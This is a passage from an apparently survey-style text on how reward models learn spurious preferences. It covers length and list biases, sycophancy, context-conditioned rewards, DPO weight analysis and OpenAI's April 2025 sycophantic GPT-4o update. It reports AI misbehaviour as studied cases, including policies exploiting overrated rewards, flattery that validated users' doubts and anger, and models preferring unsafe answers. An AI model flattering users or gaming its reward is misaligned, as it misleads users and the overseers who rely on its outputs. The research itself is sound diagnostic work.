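The correction reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models. It also weakened the old model's bias toward padding and the newer models' bias against it, and significantly reduced the answer-order bias in three models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1 per cent after the correction for hedging and fell to 69.3 after the corrections for length and order. In a test closer to actual use, where each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to a maths problem, the length correction raised accuracy from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent.

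The correction did not work for sycophancy. Whenever it made a model agree less with wrong suggestions, it either made the model agree less with right ones too or had some other drawback. The researchers infer that the model represents agreement with the user along the same direction as useful information about the answer, so removing one removes the other. They think the style bias resists correction for a similar reason.

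Removing even the biases that respond to this treatment carries some risk. In one test, the researchers attached a low, medium or high confidence rating to each answer and measured how closely a reward model's preference for high ratings correlated with its ability to answer the question. Removing the directions for confidence raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model. In another, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, because that model's preference for high confidence had been partly justified.

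### Looking without a list

Both studies tested features that researchers had chosen in advance. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a program to find them. They converted each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, took the difference between the two answers in a pair, and trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that has to describe each input with only a few features, in this case about four per pair from a set of 32. For each feature, a language model read pairs in which it was prominent and described the clearest difference between the answers, such as "refuses user's request". The researchers kept a description only if a language model could use it to recognise the same difference in new pairs. Finally, they used a regression to estimate how each feature affected an answer's chance of being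 preferred, with length held constant.

The features accounted for about two-thirds of what an ordinary reward model could predict beyond chance. They also matched many of the reasons people gave for their choices. In one dataset, some raters had written explanations, and 60 per cent of these matched one of the about four features active in the pair being judged, compared with 33 per cent for randomly chosen inactive features.

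Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. In all seven, people tended to prefer direct answers and structured formatting. Many other preferences differed between data from voluntary votes on Reddit and in the chatbot arena and data that researchers had collected from annotators.

| Feature | Where people liked it | Where people disliked it |
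|---|---|---|
| A flippant joke in place of advice | Reddit, the arena | HH-RLHF |
| An informal, expressive tone | The arena | PRISM |
| A critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit | Community |

The datasets differ most sharply on safety. In the arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect there, and the strongest examples were correct refusals of toxic requests. In HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered the chance by 14 points. A developer who mixes the two datasets is therefore training on contradictory preferences. The way people voted may not be the cause, since the datasets also differ in who took part, what they asked and who wrote the answers.

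In the Community dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three-quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The researchers read the examples and concluded that sustainability was simply irrelevant to those questions. The raters' preference was therefore reasonable, but a reward model could learn a shortcut from it and mark down sustainability even when somebody asks about it.

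Movva and colleagues note that a model can learn a feature that did not cause people's choices. They tested the refusal feature by swapping the winner and loser in the 1,000 arena pairs where it was strongest and training a new reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2 was 46.2 per cent, up from 8.9 per cent with the original labels. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so the original model had learned to prefer unsafe answers. Scores on the other parts of the benchmark did not change significantly. This experiment is much better evidence than the regression because the researchers changed only the labels.

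### Surface patterns in the benchmark itself

Several of these studies rely on RewardBench or its successor, RewardBench 2, to show that a fix did no harm. Ravuru and Srivastava searched RewardBench 2 for surface patterns with their own discovery method. A language model proposes patterns as short pieces of code, such as a test for more than three bullet points, and the program keeps those that predict the label in one part of the data and again in another. They ran the method separately on each of the benchmark's six subsets.

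| Subset | Pattern | Typical of | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | A refusal phrase after a request for personal information | Chosen answers | 161 |
| Math | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen answers | 22.7 |
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected answers | 6.4 |
| Factuality | Section headers | Chosen answers | 2.8 |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected answers | 2.0 |
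| Precise instruction following | None of 95 candidates | | |

In the Focus subset, 82 per cent of the answers over 300 words were rejected. Combined with the odds ratio, this implies that about 42 per cent of the shorter answers were rejected. A reward model that simply penalised length would therefore score well on this subset. The newer models that penalise padding also score highly on RewardBench 2, but nobody has shown that the two are connected.

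Not every pattern in the table is spurious. When a user asks for someone's private details, a refusal is probably the right answer, so right answers will naturally contain refusal phrases. The opening about solving a problem step by step is more suspicious, since a wrong solution can begin the same way. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward model on these patterns, so they found opportunities for shortcuts in the benchmark but no evidence that models use them. Still, an unchanged benchmark score is weaker evidence for a fix than it seems.

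### How a small preference becomes a large one

A reward model that slightly favours lists may look harmless, because the preference changes few rankings. Training a policy on its scores can magnify the effect enormously. The usual objective, average reward minus β times the KL divergence, has a known best solution in which each answer's probability is proportional to

starting probability × exp(score / β)

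Suppose lists get b extra points, whatever they contain, and are otherwise no better or worse than prose. Then

odds of a list after training = odds before × exp(b / β)

If 8 per cent of answers are lists at the start, β is 0.1 and lists get a bonus of 0.24, the share of lists rises to 49 per cent, even though that bonus gives a list only a 56 per cent chance of beating an equally good prose answer under the reward model. With β at 0.05, the share would rise to 91 per cent.

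Eisenstein and colleagues saw a change of this size in their 2023 experiments with reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In their data for a helpful assistant, about 8 per cent of both winning and losing answers were lists, so the labels did not favour lists. Yet after reinforcement learning, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists for three of the five reward models they examined. The reward models must have learned the preference from something that tends to accompany lists or from their earlier training, but the researchers did not establish which.

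Other changes exaggerated a tendency visible in the data. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, and the policy's summaries doubled in length. They also copied more from the original text. When the researchers rewarded factual consistency instead, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes.

The experiments also showed that equally accurate reward models disagree when they are used to select a policy's answers or train the policy. When one model picked the best of many answers, it rated its choice much higher than models from other pretraining runs did, and this also happened with larger models. During reinforcement learning, the policy moved towards answers that its own reward model overrated, so the reward models agreed less and less about its answers, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

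Averaging several reward models should help if their errors differ, and it did. In the summarisation task, a larger reward model scored the answer chosen by a single model above the starting policy's answer 85.3 per cent of the time. This rose to 87.3 per cent with an average over five models from the same pretraining run, and to 90 per cent when the five came from different runs. But the averaged models still produced just as many lists and also doubled the length of summaries, because most or all of the models rewarded the same features. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as the number of models grows, the policy approaches the one that is best for their average reward, so independent errors cancel but a shared bias remains.

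These models were small by current standards, and the reward models that trained the policies had at most three billion parameters. But the mechanism does not depend on size, and a well-known failure of a much larger model followed two years later.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April the company had concluded that something was wrong and changed the system prompt as a temporary fix. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

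OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

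This fits the account of underspecified labels well, since a thumbs-up does not record why the user liked an answer. But the case does not prove that the thumbs data caused the problem, because the update also added more recent data and changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI offered only an "early assessment" that they may have caused the problem in combination. It published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal.

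The failure of the checks before release is better documented. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users, which measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. These measures resemble the signal OpenAI had just added to training, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on them. Testing the network that sorted stars and moons by position on more pictures with the same layout would miss its shortcut for the same reason.

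Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But none of the evaluations required before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because the users in the trial liked it. It later called this the wrong decision, and promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the user trials look good.

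## Stating the criterion behind each comparison

The most direct remedy for a label that omits its reason is to record the reason. For the kettle answers, the dataset would keep "accuracy: short" and "safety: long" as separate entries, and the reward model would read the criterion along with the question and the answer. The Bradley–Terry formula hardly changes:

P(A preferred to B, given context z) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

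The context z can be a criterion, a description of the user's situation or a profile of the user. *RewardAnything* (2025) defines the task as scoring answers by any principle written in ordinary language. The principle can be a list of criteria with priorities, and it need not appear in the model's training data.

In the five-voter crowd, recording each voter's criterion raised the best achievable accuracy from 68.75 to 100 per cent. But that calculation assumed that everyone understands a criterion the same way, that voters apply it and that the model uses it. There is evidence against all three assumptions.

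### Two sources of error

Pitis and colleagues divide the reward model's job into inferring the context and then evaluating the answers in that context. They borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgement "basic" if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances. Few preferences between chatbot answers are basic, since the better answer to a medical question, for example, may depend on whether a doctor is asking.

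Let Δ_z be the true difference in worth between two answers in context z, and let p(z) be the probability of that context given the question. The overall difference Δ is the average of Δ_z, weighted by p(z). The model has its own estimates of both quantities, written with hats, and combines them in the same way. Subtracting the model's overall estimate from the true value, then adding and subtracting Σ p(z) Δ̂_z, gives

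Δ − Δ̂ = Σ p(z) (Δ_z − Δ̂_z) + Σ Δ̂_z (p(z) − p̂(z))

The size of a sum is never greater than the sizes of its terms added together, so

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z) |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z| |p(z) − p̂(z)|

The first sum is the prediction error, which measures how badly the model evaluates the answers when it is given the context. The second is the inference error, which measures how badly it infers the context. A wrong inference adds more to this error when the model's prediction of the choice depends heavily on the context.

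Suppose that 60 per cent of people who ask about limescale want accuracy and 40 per cent want safety warnings. The long kettle answer is worth 2 less than the short one to the first group and 1 more to the second. On average it is worth 0.8 less, so the short answer is better overall. A model estimates these differences closely, as −1.5 and +1, but underestimates the share of people who want accuracy, at 30 per cent. Its overall estimate is +0.25, so it picks the long answer. The total error is 1.05, of which 0.3 is prediction error and 0.75 is inference error. Both errors shift the estimate towards the long answer, so the total equals the bound. If they shifted it in opposite directions, they would partly cancel.

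How much the context reveals affects which error is larger. An ordinary reward model has no context to infer, so all its error is prediction error. At the other extreme, if the context were "the preferred answer is the short one", judging the answers would be trivial, but inferring that context would be as hard as the original problem. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that between these extremes, inference error gradually replaces prediction error as the context reveals more.

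The bound follows from algebra alone, so it doesn't show that the two-step approach has a smaller total error than an ordinary reward model. If models judge well when given the context, developers would do better to spend their annotation budget on recording contexts. Keeping contexts separate would also let developers choose how to combine conflicting preferences, instead of getting a Borda count by default.

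### Pairs whose winner changes with the context

Pitis and colleagues tested whether models judge well once they know the context, using the context-dependent pairs mentioned earlier, a dataset they call Reasonable Preference Reversal. They started with about 42,000 prompts that had no single correct answer. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two answers and two criteria, so that each answer would be better under one of the criteria, and then checked its own work. After several rounds of filtering, 10,167 prompts remained for training and 1,000 for testing. Each prompt supplies two labelled items, one per criterion, for a total of more than 20,000.

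In one example, a user wants a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer covers vitamins and the history of Hawaiian pizza, and the other covers sales and supply chains. The nutrition answer wins if the criterion is verified nutritional facts and historical data, and the business answer wins if the criterion is economic impact. A second version of the dataset replaces each criterion with a scenario that implies it, such as a student writing for a nutrition class.

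A rule that ignores the context chooses the same answer under both criteria, so it is right once and wrong once, and its accuracy is 50 per cent whatever it relies on. If the nutrition answer is longer, for example, a preference for length wins under one criterion and loses under the other. Reversing the preference removes the advantage of every shortcut that depends only on the answers, including unnoticed ones, whereas balancing a dataset by length, as Singhal and colleagues did, removes only the advantage of length.

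The results confirm this. Without the context, all nine models that Pitis and colleagues tested scored between 49 and 53 per cent. On Preference Bench, an earlier dataset with stated criteria, the same models scored between 80 and 95 per cent without seeing the criteria, and adding them changed accuracy by at most about two points. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the criterion.

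A shortcut can still work when the preference reverses if it uses both the context and the answers. In the pineapple example, a model could pick the answer with more words related to the criterion. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding ambiguous items made the dataset rather easy. When they judged 100 items of each kind without seeing the labels, they agreed with 97 per cent of the labels for criteria and 95 per cent for scenarios.

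### Models that ignore the criterion

Pitis and colleagues then trained an existing seven-billion-parameter reward model, based on the language model Mistral, on about 34,000 further items. About 60 per cent came from the reversal data and the rest from an ordinary preference dataset. The table compares the resulting model with three that had no such training.

| Model | Reversal data, criterion given | Reversal data, scenario given | Arena votes, no context | Arena votes, instructed to favour bad answers |
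|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model | 86.7% | 74.9% | 77.6% | 64.8% |
| The same model after further training | 98.5% | 96.2% | 77.2% | 51.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 92.5% | 81.1% | 77.8% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 72.0% | 39.3% |

Even the ordinary Mistral reward model used a stated criterion fairly well, but it did worse when it had to infer the criterion from a scenario. Further training nearly eliminated the errors in both cases. The test items came from the same process as the training items, so these gains look larger than they would elsewhere. On Multifaceted Bench, a dataset from other researchers in which the better answer also depends on context, the same training raised accuracy from 67.9 to 78.7 per cent.

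The last column shows how often each model agreed with ordinary Chatbot Arena votes after the researchers added an instruction to rate poor answers higher. A model that reversed all its judgements would have fallen from about 77 per cent agreement to about 23. The original Mistral model fell only to 64.8 per cent, so it mostly kept its usual preferences. The retrained model fell to 51.8 per cent, so its choices had become almost unrelated to the votes but had not reversed. Its near-perfect score on the reversal data therefore overstates how reliably it follows an unusual instruction.

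The arena votes also give a rough idea of how much inferring the context matters. The retrained model's accuracy rose by only 0.9 points, to 78.1 per cent, when GPT-4 guessed the context from the question and the two answers. Accuracy rose to 90.9 per cent when GPT-4 was also told which answer had won. This suggests that guessing the voter's reason is the harder step. But a context written with knowledge of the winner may reveal it, as in the extreme case where the context names the preferred answer.

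A context that covers many questions would be cheaper to collect than a criterion for each one. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose answers as each user would. The retrained model matched 52.8 per cent of these choices without a profile and 80.3 per cent with one. When GPT-4 Turbo inferred the profile from the user's earlier choices, the model matched 63.7 per cent with two examples and 76.2 per cent with 32. The model was less accurate with a general profile than with a criterion written for the question, which fits the conjectured trade-off, although the two sets of labels came from different procedures.

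All these contexts were synthetic, but in *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had people write the criteria. Their benchmark has 3,725 pairs across nine tasks involving text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three doctoral students described ways to compare the answers, then judged each pair by the stated criterion, with ties allowed. The best existing model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched their judgements 66.5 per cent of the time, or 76.7 per cent with ties excluded.

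To see whether models were using the criteria, Jin and colleagues first asked each model which answer it preferred when given no criterion. They then compared its accuracy on pairs where the criterion supported that preference with its accuracy on pairs where the criterion opposed it. Accuracy was 26.3 per cent lower on the opposed pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5 per cent lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but the problem would not have been visible from the overall score of either model.

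Training on ordinary preference pairs did not teach models to follow criteria. Jin and colleagues trained a reward model on 248,000 general pairs and 69,000 pairs with a stated criterion, and it matched 75.3 per cent of the judgements on the text task. Without the pairs that stated a criterion, accuracy dropped to 54.9 per cent. The language model they started from scored 61.4 per cent, so learning general preferences may have made it less responsive to criteria. However, the two scores come from different ways of choosing an answer. For image generation, leaving out the criteria made almost no difference.

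### Examples in place of a stated criterion

Most users never describe what they want, but they may leave a history of choices. A personalised reward model can receive a few of a user's earlier comparisons, with each answer marked "chosen" or "rejected", and is supposed to work out the user's criterion and apply it to a new pair. In September 2026, Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Using Context Is Not Enough* by swapping the marks and leaving the text unchanged. They kept only the swaps that should have reversed the correct answer for the new pair. The models changed their initially correct predictions just 14 per cent of the time.

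The models did make some use of the histories. On a dataset with two kinds of user, one who values helpfulness and one who values honesty, adding the history raised a small model's accuracy on the training pairs from 48 to 97 per cent. But its accuracy on new pairs was only 53 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts in the added histories, such as which questions the user had asked before.

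An explicit instruction did not reliably solve the problem. In both training and testing, the researchers told the model to pay attention to the marks, compare the chosen and rejected answers, and infer what the user likes.

| | Two kinds of user | Four kinds of user |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that changed after the swap, no instruction | 6.8% | 20.8% |
| Predictions that changed after the swap, with instruction | 9.0% | 8.2% |
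| Accuracy on new pairs, no instruction | 53.3% | 60.5% |
| Accuracy on new pairs, with instruction | 54.0% | 58.8% |

This test used one model with half a billion parameters and histories of only four comparisons. The instruction did not name a criterion such as honesty, so the result does not contradict the gains that Pitis and colleagues got from stating one. Larger models might respond better to both.

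Wang and colleagues had more success when they stored the history in the model's weights. For each earlier comparison, their method makes a temporary change to part of the network:

new W = old W + η v (k_chosen − k_rejected)ᵀ

Here W is a matrix of weights, η sets the size of the change, k is the network's internal representation of an answer, and v is a direction associated with higher scores. After the change, new answers that resemble the chosen one tend to score higher. Swapping the marks reverses the sign of the change, so the marks almost certainly affect the model's predictions. Swapping them changed 78 per cent of predictions. Accuracy on new pairs with two kinds of user rose to 75.4 per cent.

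Examples in the input can also convey the criterion if the model has learned to use them. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model trained to do this. Given examples with reversed preferences, it followed them with up to 89 per cent accuracy, even when they favoured more harmful or dishonest answers. Ordinary reward models gained nothing from the examples. Because a steerable model can follow harmful preferences too, a developer has to control who supplies the examples.

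### Raters who do not apply the criterion

A reward model that fits its labels perfectly will still learn the wrong criterion if the raters did not apply the intended one. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), an early study of this problem, compared overall ratings with judgements on ten specific kinds of error. One group of crowdworkers gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group marked whether each answer contained each kind of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors had much less effect.

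Asking about factual errors separately should therefore help, but other flaws in an answer may still influence the ratings. Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and, where possible, to judge each criterion independently. As a test, they included some answers to a different question from the one shown. Being irrelevant doesn't make an answer less factual, but the crowdworkers marked more factual errors in these answers, probably because a bad overall impression affected how they judged everything else.

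In a second experiment, the researchers gave the chatbots hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. They also checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
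| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers judged the authoritative answers the least accurate, although the crowdworkers had rated them the most accurate. The cautious answers probably contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers are not neutral judges of their own hypothesis, but they would have to be very wrong about the facts for that to explain a reversal this large.

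If a developer trained a reward model on the crowdworkers' judgements, an assertive tone would still help predict the winner, even though every label would have "factual accuracy" as its stated criterion. Hosking and colleagues did not train such a model, but the crowdworkers' bias towards assertive answers is in the same direction as the penalty for expressing doubt that Fein and colleagues later found in reward models.

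Raters who share a bias agree with one another, so high agreement would not reveal this problem. Agreement about factual errors was already good, at 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, though lower than the 0.94 for refusals. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained raters with a financial incentive to be careful. Their results also give some support for stating criteria, since crowdworkers who checked for errors before giving an overall score let those errors affect the score more than those who had not.

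Some raters do not apply a criterion consistently to the same content. Ghafouri and colleagues studied ratings of how harmful requests were, from 0 to 100. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

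In a different dataset, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. People may have no preference about such an exchange, in which case a more precise criterion would not help. Ghafouri and colleagues propose excluding such ratings or giving them less weight, but have not yet tested whether this improves reward models.

### Criteria that people read differently

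A careful and consistent rater can still apply a different criterion from the one the developer intended, for example by reading "helpful" differently. Asking a rater the same question again does not reveal this, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understand a criterion, or using statistical methods from survey research to find questions that different groups interpret differently. They do not measure how often such differences occur in preference data.

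If two people understand "helpful" in the same way but disagree because they want different things, a personalised model may be the solution. If they disagree because they understand the word differently, the developer should first rewrite the question using a more specific criterion, such as "gives steps the user can carry out today".

Good criteria are hard to write. Jin and colleagues asked annotators for full sentences describing a specific respect in which to compare two answers, and still discarded 23 per cent of the items because the criterion was too vague or too specific. A vague criterion still leaves the reason for the preference unclear. A very specific one may fit only one pair of answers, so a model learns little from it that it can apply to other pairs.

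They discarded another 15 per cent because the annotators could not agree on the winner, even when given the criterion. Agreement was substantial, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the annotators were three doctoral students in computer science who had also written the criteria, so a larger and more varied group would probably agree less. Removing the disputed pairs makes a benchmark more reliable but also removes evidence of which criteria people understand differently.

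### Finding out what went wrong

Suppose a reward model has to score the kettle answers by accuracy, and it scores the long one higher despite the mistake about rust. The score alone does not show the cause, and each possible cause needs a different check.

| Possible failure | What may have happened | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The criterion is vague | Voters took accuracy to mean thoroughness | Ask them what it means, or reword it and see whether their votes change |
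| The voters did not apply it | They trusted a confident answer without looking anything up | Compare their votes with a chemist's |
| The model does not use it | Voters picked the short answer, but the model favours the long one under any criterion | Change only the criterion and see whether the scores change |

Paying for expert raters would waste money if the model doesn't use the criterion. If the votes are wrong, more training would make the model worse, because it would reproduce the errors more closely.

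Two methods from November 2026 make such checks easier by isolating the effect of a criterion. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) includes a test in which a language model judges two answers by one criterion from a written rubric. The model must cite evidence from both answers and can declare a tie. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) has some AI judges score answers with the criterion and others without it. Comparing their scores helps show whether the criterion matters for a given question and whether it explains why one answer in a pair beat the other. If the judges who never saw the criterion prefer the same answer just as strongly, a reward model cannot learn much about that criterion from the pair.

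Even a model whose scores change correctly with the criterion may be using a shortcut. It could favour the longer answer whenever the criterion is completeness and the shorter one whenever it is brevity. If the longer answer in a pair is also more complete, changing the criterion from completeness to brevity would correctly reverse the model's preference, even though it compared the answers only by length.

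## Shortcuts learned from correct labels, and training on ties

A reward model could learn to count words even if every vote in its training data followed one stated criterion without error. This could happen with the thousand household questions, because the more complete answer was always the longer one. Most real data also contain pairs in which the shorter answer is more complete. Whether those pairs are enough to keep the model from learning to count words depends largely on how accurately it can measure completeness.

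### Agents with the right reward and the wrong goal

In the video game CoinRun, an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. The game rewards only getting the coin, but the coin is always on the right during training. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) explains that an agent can therefore confuse running to the right with getting the coin.

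*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied the same confusion in rewards learned from comparisons. The researchers knew the true reward, so they could check what the learned one had missed. Features with no bearing on the true reward, mistakes in the stated preferences, and an incomplete view of the situation made the learned reward worse. Policies trained on a faulty reward moved into situations unlike the training data, where the learned reward was high and the true reward was low.

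Correcting the labels would remove the mistakes, but the irrelevant features and the gaps in what the model can observe would remain.

### Where the weights settle

Tien and colleagues found these effects by experiment. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar effect from the training loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The same mathematics applies to an ordinary reward model that scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features.

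For each pair, let Δφ be the winner's features minus the loser's, and let θ be the weights, counted from where training started. Two averages over the training pairs matter:

μ = average of Δφ

Σ = average of Δφ Δφᵀ

So μ is the winners' average lead on each feature, and Σ records how large the leads are and how they go together. While the score gaps are small, the logistic function is almost a straight line, and the average gradient of the loss is roughly

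−(β/2) μ + (β²/4) Σθ

Here β is DPO's price for moving away from the starting model. For an ordinary reward model it is 1. The weights stop changing when the gradient reaches zero, which happens at

Σθ = (2/β) μ

With just two features, completeness (c) and length (s), and β = 1, the solution for length is

weight on length = 2 (Σ_cc μ_s − Σ_cs μ_c) / (Σ_cc Σ_ss − Σ_cs²)

Length can gain weight in the formula in two ways. In what Moya and colleagues call mean spurious bias, winners are longer on average, so μ_s is not zero. In correlation leakage, length correlates with completeness, so Σ_cs is not zero and some of the weight that belongs to completeness shifts to length. When longer answers are also more complete, the two terms have opposite signs and can partly cancel.

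Suppose winners lead by 0.2 in completeness on average. The squared lead averages 1 on each feature, and the product of the two leads averages 0.8.

| Winners' average lead in length | Weight on completeness | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | −0.89 |
| 0.16 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

If winning answers are not longer than losing ones, the model penalises length, because an answer that is longer but not more complete than its rival tends to lose. If winners lead by as much in length as in completeness, the model weights the two features equally. It gives length zero weight only when the winners' lead in length is exactly 0.16.

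Moya and colleagues prove that mean bias or leakage leaves some weight on the spurious features in all but a vanishingly small set of cases. They treat exact cancellation, as in the middle row, as an exception.

### When correct labels remove the shortcut

Correct labels can produce that exception. Suppose the votes follow a Bradley–Terry rule that depends only on completeness, and that before anyone votes, the two answers' differences in length and completeness are normally distributed around zero with a correlation of 0.8. Winners then tend to be longer only because they tend to be more complete. If they lead by 0.2 in completeness on average, they lead by 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in length, and the model gives length no weight.

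The same holds for any number of features. Let w be the weights in the voters' rule, with a zero for every spurious feature. When the differences are normal, the winners' average lead is

μ = k Σw

for some positive number k. Substituting this into the equation for the final weights gives θ = (2k/β) w. Every weight that is zero in the voters' rule is therefore zero in the model.

The normal distribution matters only because the analysis replaces the logistic curve with a straight line. With the full logistic loss and unlimited data, a model that measures the right features recovers the voters' rule whatever the distribution, as long as no feature is completely redundant, as length was in the thousand household questions. This is because no other weights predict the votes as well. With the five-voter crowd, too, length gained weight early and would eventually have lost it.

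The theorem is correct, but its scope is easy to misread because "almost all cases" covers every combination of average leads and correlations, including many that correct labels would never produce.

Moya and colleagues' simulation helps to show the difference. They ran it in three versions, each with five causal features, five spurious ones and 10,000 pairs. In one version, they drew the winners' leads directly, without voters. In another, the simulated voters used the spurious features too, so their labels broke the intended standard. Only the third version had voters who judged by the causal features alone. In that version, the weight on the spurious features rose early in training and then drifted down, which is consistent with slow correction of an early shortcut. The weight was still above the predicted level after 15,000 steps.

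Another experiment is harder to explain. According to its listed settings, the labels depended only on causal features, yet accuracy settled just below chance when the spurious features changed sign, even with 50,000 training pairs. The experiment capped the total size of the weights, which encourages a model to spread weight over correlated features, but that alone should have left accuracy above chance. Perhaps the spurious features carried some information about the winner that the causal ones lacked.

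### Quality measured through noise

The cancellation also requires the model to measure the causal features as well as the voters do. This is the least realistic assumption, because accuracy is much harder to measure than length.

Suppose each answer has a quality q with variance 1, and the better answer always wins. The model cannot measure q directly. It has a causal cue, equal to q plus random noise with variance 1, and a spurious cue with variance 1 that has a correlation of 0.9 with q. The best weights for estimating quality, a on the causal cue and b on the spurious one, satisfy

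2a + 0.9b = 1

0.9a + b = 0.9

The 2 is the variance of the causal cue, with 1 from quality and 1 from noise. The solution is a = 0.16 and b = 0.76, so the spurious cue gets nearly five times as much weight. If the noise in the causal cue had a variance of 0.05, the 2 would become 1.05, and the solution would be a = 0.79 and b = 0.19.

| Noise variance in the causal cue | Weight on causal cue | Weight on spurious cue | Accuracy while the correlation holds | Accuracy if it reverses |
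|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 93.6% | 90.3% |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 86.9% | 19.5% |

No label in this example is wrong, and no voter considers the spurious cue. The model relies on that cue because it indicates quality better than the causal cue does in the training data. Stating the criterion would change nothing, since all the voters already use the same one.

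Collecting more votes would not help either, because 0.16 and 0.76 are the weights that unlimited data would give. More generally, Moya and colleagues split a model's shortfall in deployment into two parts. One part comes from the limited sample and shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs. The other comes from the difference between training and deployment, and it stays the same however many pairs a developer collects from the same source.

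How much harm the spurious weights do depends on that difference. If the causal features keep the same average leads, and score gaps are small, the training objective (the loss with its sign reversed) changes by about

(β/2) × spurious weights × change in the winners' average lead on the spurious features

If winners in deployment are longer by the same amount as in training, this is zero, and the weight on length does no damage on average.

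The paper's test on a small neural network resembles the noisy example. Simulated voters judged each item only by its hidden quality. The network received a scrambled mixture of causal and spurious features. The causal features reflected quality with a noise level of 1, while the spurious ones included a single number with a noise level of 0.15. When the researchers reversed the spurious correlations, the network was right only about a quarter of the time, and increasing the training set from 2,000 pairs to 128,000 did not improve its accuracy.

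### Training on ties

If more data of the same kind don't help, Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in their spurious features. They choose the "winner" of each tie at random and mix the ties with the ordinary pairs, without changing the loss function.

Nothing can predict a random label, and a confident wrong guess raises the logistic loss more than a confident right one lowers it. Suppose two kettle answers are equally good, but the model scores one 2 points higher because it uses more headings. The loss is 0.13 if the random label favours that answer and 2.13 if it doesn't, an average of 1.13. If the model scored both answers equally, the loss would be 0.69 either way. Training therefore closes the gap by reducing the weight on headings.

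Let α be the share of ordinary pairs in the mixture, λ the average squared difference in a spurious feature among the ordinary pairs, and v the same quantity among the ties. Then

new spurious weight / old spurious weight ≤ αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)v)

If ties make up 10 per cent of the data and differ as much as ordinary pairs do, the spurious weight falls to at most 90 per cent of its old value. If the squared differences in the ties are five times as large, it falls to at most 64 per cent, or to at most 32 per cent if such ties make up 30 per cent of the data. A few ties with large differences can therefore reduce the spurious weight more than many ties with small ones.

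The formula assumes that score gaps are small, that spurious features all vary equally and independently, and that adding ties does not increase the combined effect of mean bias and leakage. In the paper's simulations with linear models, the measured reductions followed the formula closely.

### The hotel experiment

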